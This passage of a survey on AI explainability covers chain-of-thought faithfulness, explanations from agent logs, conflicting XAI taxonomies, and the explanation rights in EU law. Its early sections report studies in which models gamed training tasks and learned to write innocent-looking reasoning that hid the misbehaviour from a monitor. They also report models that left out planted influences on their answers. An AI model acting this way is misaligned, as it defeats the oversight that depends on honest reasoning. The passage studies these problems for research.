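Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network. To test this, they generated many reasoning texts for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model acknowledged it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions, while two others stayed below 50%. With subtler hints, extra attempts hardly raised the rate for any of the three. In any case, an applicant who receives only one text doesn't benefit if another attempt would have mentioned the hint.

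Another of their experiments separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads the question x and the reasoning c. Let xₕ be the question with the hint, and cₕ the reasoning that the model writes after reading xₕ. Then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures how the model's answers change when it reads the reasoning that the hint produced, but not the hint itself. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was significant for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning didn't acknowledge the opinion. The written reasoning therefore helped cause the answers.

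This is good evidence against dismissing the reasoning altogether, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is candid. Suppose a branch manager adds a note saying "I'd refuse this one", and the model responds by writing a one-sided case against the applicant. That case may really lead to the refusal, but it omits the note, which the applicant would most need to know about to contest the decision.

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to someone monitoring a model, who only needs some sign of misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues accept this use, citing work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which written reasoning revealed that models were gaming their training tasks. When training also rewarded reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor, models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

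The benefit for monitoring can also be small. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers that a model had tailored to a user's preference. Given one answer that followed a cue and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 71% to 73% of the time. Access to the answering model's written reasoning improved this by only 1 or 2 percentage points for cues in the user's message, and by no detectable amount for cues from tools.

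Written steps are most informative when a model can't reach the answer without them. On a hard problem, a model may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the computation. The loan rule is simple enough for a small network to apply in one pass, so a language model could decide to refuse the loan before writing anything, then write any reasoning that fits. Its reasoning about the applicant therefore deserves more suspicion than, say, its working for a long repayment schedule.

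Researchers can test whether a model needs a step in its written reasoning by deleting that step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answered that √144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted. If the answer changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the deletion can leave a text unlike anything the model would write. Better performance with written steps doesn't prove that a model uses their content either. Some models solve more problems when they generate meaningless dots before answering, apparently because the extra tokens allow more computation.

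### Answers to "Why did you say that?"

When someone asks a model to explain an earlier answer, it generates new text from the conversation so far, and that text need not describe the computation behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared the explanation with the computation when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network used features for exact addition alongside a shortcut that resembled looking up the sum of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When they asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues classify this account as incomplete because it left out the shortcut. The account was also false if the network never carried a digit.

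Researchers can also plant the cause of a model's output, so that they know what a truthful explanation would include. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted fragments into a model's reasoning with instructions to omit something people would expect. One fragment told it to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and a more extreme one gave hatred of humans as the reason. As the title indicates, the models generally did not disclose this influence.

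### Explaining an agent's run of actions

An agent carries out a task through many actions, such as searching records and sending emails. Suppose a lending agent looks up an applicant's debt, later reads an email proving that she has paid it off, but does not update its notes and refuses her the loan. A feature attribution for the final decision could correctly show that the high debt figure led to the refusal. But the applicant needs to know that the figure was out of date, and the developers need to know at which step the agent should have updated it.

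The explanandum is now the whole run, which Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write as

(s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s is the agent's internal state, a is an action and o is what the agent observes as a result. Software can record the actions and observations directly, so they don't depend on the agent's description of them. Any reasoning in the log is still the agent's own account, and Chaduvula and colleagues recommend checking it against what the agent did.

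One study compared feature attribution with explanations based on agents' logs. Attribution worked fairly well on a simple task, sorting job adverts into IT and other jobs. When the researchers altered the inputs slightly, the rankings of important words stayed similar for a linear model, with a correlation of 0.86, but less so for a neural network, with a correlation of 0.61. For agents, the researchers used GPT-5 to review the logs of 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks. It flagged six kinds of error without being given the outcome of each task.

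Losing track of the situation, as the lending agent does, was the error most associated with failure in the airline tasks. GPT-5 flagged it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this error and 73.5% of those without it. Incorrect use of tools was more common in successful runs than in failed ones, perhaps because the agent could recover from it. In the web tasks, GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in 48% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones.

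These results are suggestive at best. Two successes are too few for a comparison. The percentages for the airline tasks imply 31 successful runs, but the paper reports 28 elsewhere. The flags also identify errors that accompany failure without establishing that they cause it.

Chaduvula and colleagues applied SHAP to the airline runs by reducing each run to six yes-or-no flags and fitting a model that predicts success from them. SHAP could rank the kinds of error by their influence on this model's predictions, but it couldn't show where a particular run went wrong. They conclude that agents need explanations based on their logs. This is reasonable, but their comparison doesn't really test it, because the flags don't record when anything happened, so no method could have used them to find the faulty step.

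A better test of a diagnosis would be to rerun the agent from the suspect step with the error corrected. If the lending agent approved the applicant after someone updated her debt in its notes, the outdated figure would explain the refusal in Woodward's sense. Agents can behave differently from one run to the next, so the developers would have to repeat the test several times, with and without the correction.

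## Why taxonomies classify the same method differently

Most taxonomies of explanation methods predate explanations based on agents' logs, but researchers also classify much better-known methods inconsistently. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or use such taxonomies. Some put LIME under surrogate models, one under simplification and another under feature importance. Speith chose papers he considered representative and did not search the literature systematically, so the review can't show how common these conflicts are, but it gives enough detail to work out what causes them.

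### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Most of the papers share three distinctions: between models that are interpretable by design and post hoc methods, between methods for one type of model and model-agnostic methods, and between local and global explanations. Speith sorts the papers into four groups according to how they organise methods beyond that:

- By functioning, or how a method gets information out of a model. Samek and Müller have categories for methods that slightly alter the input ("local perturbation"), that use the model's internal structure, and that combine other explanations ("meta-explanation").
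- By result. McDermid and colleagues distinguish feature importance, surrogate models and examples.
- By conceptual dimensions. Five papers ask several separate questions about each method, such as what its scope is and what format its output has.
- By a mixture of these. The four mixed taxonomies include those of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Angelov and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first separate transparent models, such as linear regression and small decision trees, from post hoc methods. They divide post hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones, then sort each group by the kind of explanation. The main kinds are simplification (building a simpler model that imitates the original), feature relevance (scoring each feature), visual explanation and local explanation. They also include text explanations, explanations by example and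 changes to a network's architecture.

Speith thinks each approach suits different readers. Someone who wants to invent a method needs to know how existing ones function, while someone choosing a method for an application needs to know what it produces. He recommends conceptual taxonomies for a solid overview of the field and mixed ones for newcomers. The second recommendation is odd, because he also warns that the categories in mixed taxonomies are highly misleading, and newcomers are the least likely to notice.

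### Names, principles and facts

These are some of the conflicts Speith found. TCAV is Kim and colleagues' method for testing concept vectors. A dash means the paper doesn't classify the method.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Surrogate | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogate |
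| Counterfactuals | – | Local | Example | – |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Structure |
| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbation |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |

Some differences are only in name. "Surrogate" and "simplification" mean the same thing here, although a reader could easily take "simplification" to mean changing the original model.

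Other differences come from the criterion a taxonomy uses to divide methods. LIME reports the coefficients of its surrogate as the importance of each feature, so "surrogate" and "feature importance" both describe it correctly. McDermid and colleagues have categories for both, so even in a taxonomy based purely on results, the choice between them is arbitrary if each method can have only one label.

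Similarly, the explanation "With low debt, the lender would have approved you" is local because it concerns one person, and example-based because it describes a similar applicant who would get the loan. Belle and Papantonis discuss counterfactuals in their section on simplification. That placement is harder to defend, since finding the nearest approved applicant doesn't require a simpler model. For TCAV, "concept model" refers to the vocabulary of the explanation, while "meta-explanation" presumably refers to how the method combines results from many pictures into one fraction.

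The labels for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients conflict more seriously. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based but not integrated gradients, and Samek and Müller do the reverse. Both methods compare an input x with a baseline b, such as an applicant with no job, high debt and no guarantor. Integrated gradients moves from b to x in small steps and gives feature i the score

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x)

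DeepLIFT runs the network on b and on x. It then passes the difference in output back through the layers, dividing it among the units according to how much each contributed to the change.

Suppose the lender's model computes (J + D + 2G)/2 and caps the score at 1, and an applicant has all three advantages. The score reaches the cap halfway from the baseline to her features. The gradients are 1/2 for job, 1/2 for debt and 1 for guarantor before that point and zero after it, so integrated gradients produces attributions of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. In DeepLIFT's simplest version, the three features contribute 1/2, 1/2 and 1 to an uncapped total of 2. The cap halves the total, so DeepLIFT halves each contribution and produces the same attributions.

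DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both use an altered input and the network's internal calculations, so "perturbation" and "structure" each apply to both. The papers also contrast perturbation with different categories. McDermid and colleagues contrast it with gradients, and DeepLIFT doesn't use ordinary gradients. Samek and Müller contrast it with structure, and integrated gradients examines the network at a series of altered inputs.

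As people normally run these two methods, both need access to the inside of the network. But LIME and SHAP, which McDermid and colleagues also label perturbation-based, only require running the model. An auditor who inferred from the shared label that DeepLIFT could explain a lender's model without access to its internals would be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also points out that DeepLIFT has several variants with different rules, so its classification can depend on which variant an author treats as standard.

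### Categories that overlap

Two categories can be mutually exclusive only if they describe the same property. "Local" describes an explanation's scope and "visual" describes its format, and every combination of scope and format exists. A saliency map is local and visual, a sentence about one loan refusal is local and textual, a chart of approval rates is global and visual, and the printed loan rule is global and textual.

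When LIME explains why a picture was classified as a wolf by highlighting the snow in it, the explanation fits all four of the main categories that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use, because it concerns one picture, displays the result visually, relies on a simpler model and scores the parts of the picture. They list LIME under two of these categories, simplification and local explanation. But mixed taxonomies usually show the four categories side by side in a diagram, which suggests that each method belongs in only one. Speith singles out Minh and colleagues as an exception because they state explicitly that some methods fit several categories.

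Both Angelov et al. and Belle and Papantonis leave local and visual explanations out of the model-specific branch. This is a mistake, because a gradient map of one picture is local, visual and specific to models that have gradients.

Later work has not entirely avoided the problem. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites Speith's complaint about misleading names and offers a graph that links methods to what they do and who uses them. But it still divides post hoc methods broadly into example-based and feature-based ones, and a counterfactual could fit either group because it is an altered example that also picks out features.

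### The remedies, applied to LIME

Speith proposes a taxonomy that treats functioning, result and output format as separate dimensions, alongside the three common distinctions, and lets a method belong to more than one category on a dimension. He also suggests a searchable database of classified methods and a decision tree to help people find a suitable one. Sokol and Flach had already separated more than 30 properties, which they record for each method on a "fact sheet". Vilone and Longo, in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, instead give priority to output format, sorting methods into numeric, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed.

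Other researchers have tried to unify the vocabulary. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel combined the terms from more than 50 surveys and arranged the terms by the steps of building an explanation system: defining the problem, choosing the explainer and measuring the result. Graziani and colleagues invited 18 experts to a public meeting and compiled definitions from eight fields, including law, sociology and healthcare. They wanted to reduce misunderstandings between fields without imposing one taxonomy over another.

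Zhong records the steps that produce an explanation. Each step has one of five roles: giving the data meaning, reading the model's mechanism, recording its outputs, doing further analysis, and selecting what to tell the recipient. Each claim comes with its source, scope, assumptions and limitations.

| Scheme | Place of LIME | What a user learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speith | Post hoc, local, model-agnostic; perturbation; surrogate and feature relevance | The scores come from an imitation of the model near one input |
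| Sokol and Flach | One entry for each of more than 30 properties | A lot of detail, but no quick overview |
| Vilone and Longo | Mixed | The output combines formats |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Post hoc, local, model-agnostic; processing; visual; feature importance or contrastive | What LIME has in common with SHAP |
| Graziani and colleagues | Feature attribution in one table, local surrogate in another | Two correct descriptions, without a link between them |
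| Zhong | A sequence of steps | Where each score comes from and what it depends on |

Speith's dimensions resolve the conflict over LIME, but they work less well for counterfactuals. He puts counterfactuals under feature relevance with TCAV because, he argues, both quantify the relevance of features. But a counterfactual such as "With low debt, the lender would have approved you" doesn't quantify how relevant debt or any other feature was. He suggests subcategories for different types of feature, which would separate counterfactuals from TCAV but still leave them under feature relevance.

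He also considers classifying methods by fidelity, his word for faithfulness, and expects model-specific methods to do better because they use the model's internals. Guided backpropagation is a counterexample, since it uses a network's internals but failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Fidelity can also vary between cases, as it does with LIME's surrogate D + G, so a single rating for LIME wouldn't tell an applicant whether to rely on it.

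Schwalbe and Finzel put LIME and SHAP in the same row of their table of methods, although their text calls LIME a "corner case" because its linear model may itself serve as an explanation. The two methods can score the refused applicant's job differently, but a lender choosing between them from the table would have no reason to expect this. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) cites studies in which the two methods rarely agreed, although Krishna and colleagues found close agreement between them on images. Coverage, the range of inputs for which an explanation stays accurate, would help the lender understand LIME's limits, but Schwalbe and Finzel discuss it as a way to evaluate explanations and don't include it in the table.

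The label "visual" in the same row suits LIME's explanations of pictures, but for a loan application LIME produces three numbers, which software can print or draw as bars. Classifying by format generally has this weakness. Speith reports that Vilone and Longo label integrated gradients visual and SHAP numerical, although both methods calculate one number per feature. Vilone and Longo think numbers suit experts better than lay people, so a lender could still use their scheme to choose a display after choosing a method.

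The paper by Graziani and colleagues shows that even a shared vocabulary is hard to apply consistently. It puts LIME in two places, and it recommends local techniques for achieving interpretability even though its table of techniques lists no local family as providing it.

Zhong's scheme tells the user most about a particular explanation. For the refused applicant, a record of the miniature version of LIME would include roughly the following:

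- Data: J, D and G mean a steady job, low debt and a guarantor.
- Model: the method reads nothing inside it.
- Outputs: the lender's decisions for her and for the three people who differ from her in one feature.
- Additional analysis: fitting the formula D + G to those four decisions.
- Selection: telling her that low debt or a guarantor would have led to approval.

The record would also show that the formula is reliable only near her case. If the lender had named its features x17, x42 and x88, the gap would appear in the data step, but an ordinary label such as "local, post hoc" would not change.

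The record also distinguishes explanations that look identical. If the lender prints the rule it applies, that rule comes directly from the model, whereas an auditor who works out the same rule from the lender's decisions is relying on additional analysis and could be wrong. A classification by format would label both explanations as rules. The record is also useful for hybrid methods, such as one that calculates Shapley values and then searches for a counterfactual by changing the most influential features first. Several labels can be valid for such a method, but they don't show the order of the steps.

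Zhong acknowledges that a complete record in the scheme doesn't make an explanation faithful or understandable, and that other frameworks could be extended to hold the same information. The comparison with those frameworks covers only three methods, which Zhong selected and classified without a second coder, and it didn't involve any users.

### What a good taxonomy must do

*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) lists unambiguousness and completeness as qualities of a good taxonomy. To be unambiguous, a taxonomy needs a separate dimension for each question and must specify whether a method can have several answers to the same question. Its definitions must also be clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. Researchers could test this by asking people to classify unfamiliar methods independently and measuring how often they agree. Zhong proposes such a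 test for the five roles but has not carried it out.

Completeness can make a taxonomy less useful. Speith objects that it is hard to keep an overview of more than 30 properties. A database would reduce this problem by letting users search by the few properties they care about. His decision tree would also hide the other properties, but it would need the right questions. Suppose a developer has to explain why an existing model refused an applicant, without looking inside the model. Questions about stage, applicability and scope would not be enough to choose between LIME, SHAP and a search for counterfactuals. The developer would also have to know whether the applicant wants advice or an account of how each fact affected her result.

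A taxonomy should therefore separate methods that its users need to treat differently, so the right grouping depends on who uses it. A programmer may reasonably group LIME with SHAP because both run the model on altered inputs, but an applicant who wants advice needs a taxonomy that separates them. Speith accepts that taxonomies can differ in this way, but concedes that they would then fail as strict ontologies, which are formal accounts of what kinds of things exist.

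Pluralism is convincing when the labels can be true together, as with "surrogate" and "feature importance" for LIME. It doesn't justify contradictory answers to questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as whether DeepLIFT needs access to a network's internals or whether a model-specific method can be local. When two taxonomies label a method differently, a reader can restate each label as a full sentence about the method. If both sentences are true, the reader can use whichever label is more helpful, but if they contradict each other, the reader has to check how the method works.

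## Whether explainability can be defined

Restating a taxonomy's labels as full sentences can clarify what a method does, but not whether its output counts as an explanation. That depends on what "explanation" means, and researchers have defined it in incompatible ways. Some would replace the word with a description of who needs what information. Others would drop the concept, write a definition that leaves the audience and purpose to be specified, or define only narrower goals. Courts and standards bodies have had to act before researchers agreed on a definition.

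### Role, audience and capability

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, whose first author also led the 2018 taxonomy, think that "explanation" has no single technical meaning. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. "Explanation" is what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called a suitcase word. It holds several meanings, and XAI researchers switch between technical and everyday ones without noticing.
2. People use explanations in different roles, such as debugging a system or assigning blame, and an explanation that suits one role may be useless in another.
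3. What people can follow depends on how much they know about the technology and the subject.
4. What a system can explain depends on its access to its own reasoning. A decision tree can supply the rule at each branch, but a face-recognition network can supply only the equations attached to its units.
5. Researchers should therefore judge an explanation by its role, its audience and the system's capabilities, not by whether it fits a general definition.

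The main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs. The passenger needs to know that the swerve protected someone's life. A court wants to know which rules led to the decision, so it can decide who is responsible for the damage.

This example shows that people ask different questions, but not that "explanation" changes its meaning. Van Fraassen would say that all three want an answer to a why-question but differ in the kind of reason they want. "Explanation" could have one meaning even though every explanation depends on a question and an audience, just as "distance" has one meaning even though every distance depends on two places.

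A further difficulty is that some roles don't require the truth. The paper lists "trust and confidence building" among the needs of people affected by a decision, and a comforting falsehood can build confidence. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues compare systems that win trust without deserving it to "dark patterns", designs that trick users into acting against their own goals, and add that marketing can mislead whole organisations in the same way.

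They also include accuracy and faithfulness among a system's capabilities, but don't clearly distinguish them. They write that saliency maps aren't very accurate, but then call one accurate because it is true to a faulty model, even though it highlights the hospital's name on a cancer scan. Under faithfulness, they say that such maps are not faithful to the model's processing.

In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue that an account based on audiences also has to include the source of an explanation. An "introspective" explanation comes from the process that made the decision. A "post-hoc rationalisation" contains only what an outside observer could have worked out, and the recipient may be unable to tell which kind they have received. They think an accident investigator needs the introspective kind, but suggest that when a service robot surprises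 its user, a plausible explanation may be better than a true one. This advice is risky because if a faulty sensor made the robot take a long route, a plausible story would hide the fault.

### Pursuing the goals directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the field needs the concept of interpretability. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, correctly formalizes it.

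She then argues that people often want interpretability only as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and that they can pursue these goals without interpreting the algorithm. Researchers who call the lack of interpretability "the problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem and so overlook other solutions.

For example, an auditor who suspects a lender of sex discrimination could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A regulator could check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with later repayments. Neither would have to know how the model works. Some requests for reasons can also be answered without that knowledge. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) notes that Krishnan distinguishes causal explanations from justificatory ones. The applicant's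 high debt and lack of a guarantor caused the refusal. To justify refusing people like her, the lender would need evidence about repayment and an argument that the policy is fair, neither of which it would find inside the model.

Afroogh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about post hoc explanations of complex models. They want qualified experts to test a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. People could then rely on the model's consistent performance without understanding how it works. Afroogh and colleagues would still study how it works for technical purposes.

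Krishnan's argument works well for discrimination and less well for contesting a decision. Suppose the lender recorded the applicant's debt wrongly. Even if the model passed every test of fairness and reliability, the applicant would have no reason to check that record unless she knew the refusal depended on it. Tests can also miss faults that nobody thought to look for. The X-ray model that relied on the word "portable" could score well at one hospital and fail at another, and a faithful explanation would give doctors a reason to expect this. Krishnan claims only that people can do without interpretability in many cases, so she can accept these examples, but they show that the concept is still needed in some.

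The claim that formal definitions can't be checked is also less damaging than it seems. Scientists had no exact account of warmth before they defined temperature, and they kept the definition because it was useful, not because it matched everything people had meant by "warm". Researchers could judge a definition of interpretability the same way, though no proposed measure has yet been nearly as useful as temperature.

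In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart (2022) lists two separate tasks for philosophers: clarifying the notion of interpretability and explaining its value. Krishnan's argument is a good reason to start with its value, since a lender that knows what an explanation is for can tell which properties the explanation needs.

### A definition with blanks

A definition can allow for different audiences and purposes by leaving blanks for them. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four formal definitions from software engineering and found that they mostly had the same parts. In their combined version, an explanation is information I that helps R, a typical member of a group G, to understand an explanandum X in a context C, for a goal θ. The blanks might be filled like this for two people interested in the loan rule:

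| Part | Applicant | Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanandum X | Her refusal | The lender's decisions as a whole |
| Group G | Refused applicants without technical training | Auditors |
| Context C | Before she applies again | A yearly inspection |
| Goal θ | Getting the loan next time | Finding discrimination |
| Information I | Low debt or a guarantor would have led to approval | The full rule, with approval rates for men and women |

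The information only has to contribute to understanding, because people usually explain things over several exchanges. An explainable system is then one with some means of producing explanations of itself or of another system. In one of the paper's examples, a phone app tells a man that a smart coffee machine didn't make his coffee because it was being cleaned. If the machine had told him this itself, it would have been "self-explainable".

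This is a good answer to Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, since the developer, the passenger and the court can all use the same definition and fill in its blanks differently. But it relies on the word "understand", which Leue and colleagues admit has no uniform definition either. They say people understand something if they have one or more relevant abilities. The two they pick out for explanations are comprehending how the information is presented and interpreting its content. Both are abilities to understand a message, so an applicant could have them and still believe the lender's false statement that it never lends to people with high debt.

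To exclude false explanations, Leue and colleagues end with a stricter definition, in which the information must be "provably correct" and must help "measurably". They support it with an invented scenario in which an ambulance driver asks a traffic system for a safe route through a junction. The driver needs correct information, but this only shows that explanations should be correct, and Leue and colleagues concede that something can be an explanation without being correct. They have defined a good explanation, and their standard is too high even for that. If a loan officer told an applicant the true reason her loan was refused, it wouldn't meet the definition until someone had proved it correct and measured whether it helped.

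They consider proof achievable because engineers build software from models of how it should behave. This reasoning is more plausible for a coffee machine than for a trained network. It may be infeasible to prove a statement about how a large network treats every possible applicant, and Suzuki and Wang's theorem implies that a completely faithful account of the network may be too long to read.

A better condition would require the information to be accurate enough for the goal. This would exclude the lender's false statement, which hides the option of finding a guarantor. It would allow "approve people with low debt or a guarantor", which the applicant can safely rely on as long as she keeps her job. Someone would still have to choose the goal, though. A lender could choose "fewer complaints" and send applicants true statements that don't help them contest anything.

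### Exact definitions of narrower goals

Researchers could also stop trying to define explanation in general and define each narrower goal instead. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that every paper should precisely define its own "sub-goal", including what it explains and to whom. But they don't want to abandon the general term, and they list a formal definition of explanations as the field's "holy grail".

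Their case depends on whether experiments can refute a claim. "This method explains the model" is too vague to refute, but finding a smaller change would refute "This is the smallest change that would alter the output." They complain that feature attributions and concepts have no agreed definitions that precise, and that many methods have settings whose meaning nobody has specified. For example, LIME's treatment of distant cases can change the coefficient for a steady job in the loan case from 0 to 0.25. A researcher who asks only for "an explanation" can't say which number is right, whereas the effect of changing only the applicant's job is 0.

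Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024, to show that the field neglects definitions. They searched abstracts for four keywords and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check that each paper was mainly about explainability. The model then answered 20 questions about what each paper claimed. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, and 11% gave formal definitions of interpretability or explainability. About 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

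The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Even if it is exactly 88%, the errors matter much more for the result on formal definitions than for the one on new methods. The true share for new methods would still be at least 65% if all the errors ran in the same direction, while the true share for formal definitions could be anywhere from almost zero to 23%.

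The question about definitions was also narrow and covered only whether a paper claimed to define what interpretability or explainability "entails". A paper that defined counterfactuals exactly might not count, although Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that sort of definition. They also aim their criticism at post hoc methods, but only a quarter of the papers claimed to be mainly about post hoc explanations, while about half claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by design. The survey is good evidence that new methods dominate the field, but weaker evidence that researchers fail to define their goals.

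Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. They set aside nine who had used only interpretable models. The remaining 34, about 71% of them academics, named six classes of explanation and 40 methods, 16 of which were kinds of feature attribution. The most common reasons for choosing a method were ease of use or good documentation (53%) and popularity (47%), while 29% cited rigorous research. About 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 76% said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately.

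The group was too small and academic to represent everyone who uses these methods, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply. The paper acknowledges that different tasks may need different methods, so the number of methods doesn't prove confusion. The respondents who couldn't check quality are stronger evidence for the paper's argument, because they had no definition of success to check against.

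The paper answers three objections:

- The field may be too immature for foundations, and researchers might do better to discard broken methods and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations needn't be theorems about today's methods. They can be goals and tests for future ones.
- New methods may help practitioners sooner. The reply is that sound principles can lead to larger and more lasting improvements.
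- Agreement may emerge from practice, as in deep learning, where working methods came before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of its predictions, and explainability has none.

The last reply is the most convincing, but Moshkovitz and colleagues' favourite example, counterfactual explanations, complicates it. Wachter and colleagues defined these explanations in the same paper that proposed a method for finding them, so definitions and methods can evidently develop together. Moshkovitz and colleagues do say that they aren't calling for a pause in new methods.

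Precision alone doesn't make a definition useful. Shapley values have an exact definition and a uniqueness theorem, yet they would mislead an applicant who read them as advice. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful and still useless if it tells people to change their age. Researchers need at least an informal idea of what explanations are supposed to do in order to notice such failures. This is a reason to keep "explainability" as the name of the subject while testing each method against a narrower definition.

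### What European law requires

Lawyers can't drop the general term, because European law gives people a right to explanations. Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR in 2017 as containing no binding right of this kind, but the EU's highest court has since decided otherwise. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025).

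The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The European Court of Justice interprets this as the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a result, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the Court referred to information about how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which will weigh the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

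The Court's wording favours some technical methods over others, although the Court did not choose between them. A list of a network's parameters or a complete trace of its calculations would fail. The loan rule would probably pass, because it is short enough to understand. The applicant's two counterfactuals would probably pass too, if the lender also told her that it had used her employment record, which neither of them mentions. Shapley values would show which data mattered, but not what the decision would have been with different data. An explanation based on a surrogate is doubtful because it describes an imitation of the lender's model, and the Court asked about the procedure "actually applied". The lender would at least have to show that the surrogate and the model agree on whatever it tells her.

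If an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms someone's interests, that person can also ask, under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that, unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, this right also covers decisions in which a human takes part.

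An explanation must therefore cover the organisation's decision, not just the model's output. Suppose a model recommends a refusal and a loan officer makes the final decision. The applicant would have to learn whether the officer followed the recommendation, checked it or had other reasons. LIME, SHAP and circuit analysis can't show this because they only examine the model.

It is unclear when people can start using this right. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that date but postponed several other provisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also explains. One of these is the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. For stand-alone systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, that rule applies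 only from 2 December 2027, so a lender could argue that it has no duty under Article 86 until then.

The amendment also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the relevant date, unless the systems' designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that introduced its model in 2026 and never redesigned it might therefore never have to give an applicant an explanation under Article 86. The applicant could still seek one under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

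### What standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoided a single definition. In 2021 it published four principles for explainable AI:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output or how it works.
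- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Separate principles make it easier to describe what has gone wrong. The lender's false statement about high debt gives a reason people can understand, so it satisfies the first two principles but fails on accuracy. The principle about knowledge limits concerns when a system should give no answer. If the lender designed its model for people with local credit records, the model should give no answer for someone who has just arrived from abroad. A counterfactual for that person might be accurate and easy to understand, but it wouldn't show that the lender was using the model outside its intended conditions.

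The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published more than one definition of explainability. Their 2022 vocabulary of AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors that influence its results in a way that humans can understand. It adds that an explanation should answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the result was the best. Like Krishnan, it therefore separates explanation from justification. A 2020 report on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, defines explainability as the level of understanding of how a system reached a result. On this definition, the lender would have to find out what applicants understand, not just inspect its software.

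Feature attribution seems to fit the vocabulary's definition best because it lists influential factors, but the definition doesn't specify what "influence" means. The applicant's job has a Shapley value of +2/24, although changing it alone would not reverse her refusal. Two lenders following the same standard could therefore disagree about whether to mention her job.

| Source of the requirement | What needs explaining | Suitable for the refused applicant | Likely to fall short |
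| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court of Justice, on the GDPR | How an automated decision used her data | The loan rule, or counterfactuals with a list of the data used | Parameters; a full trace |
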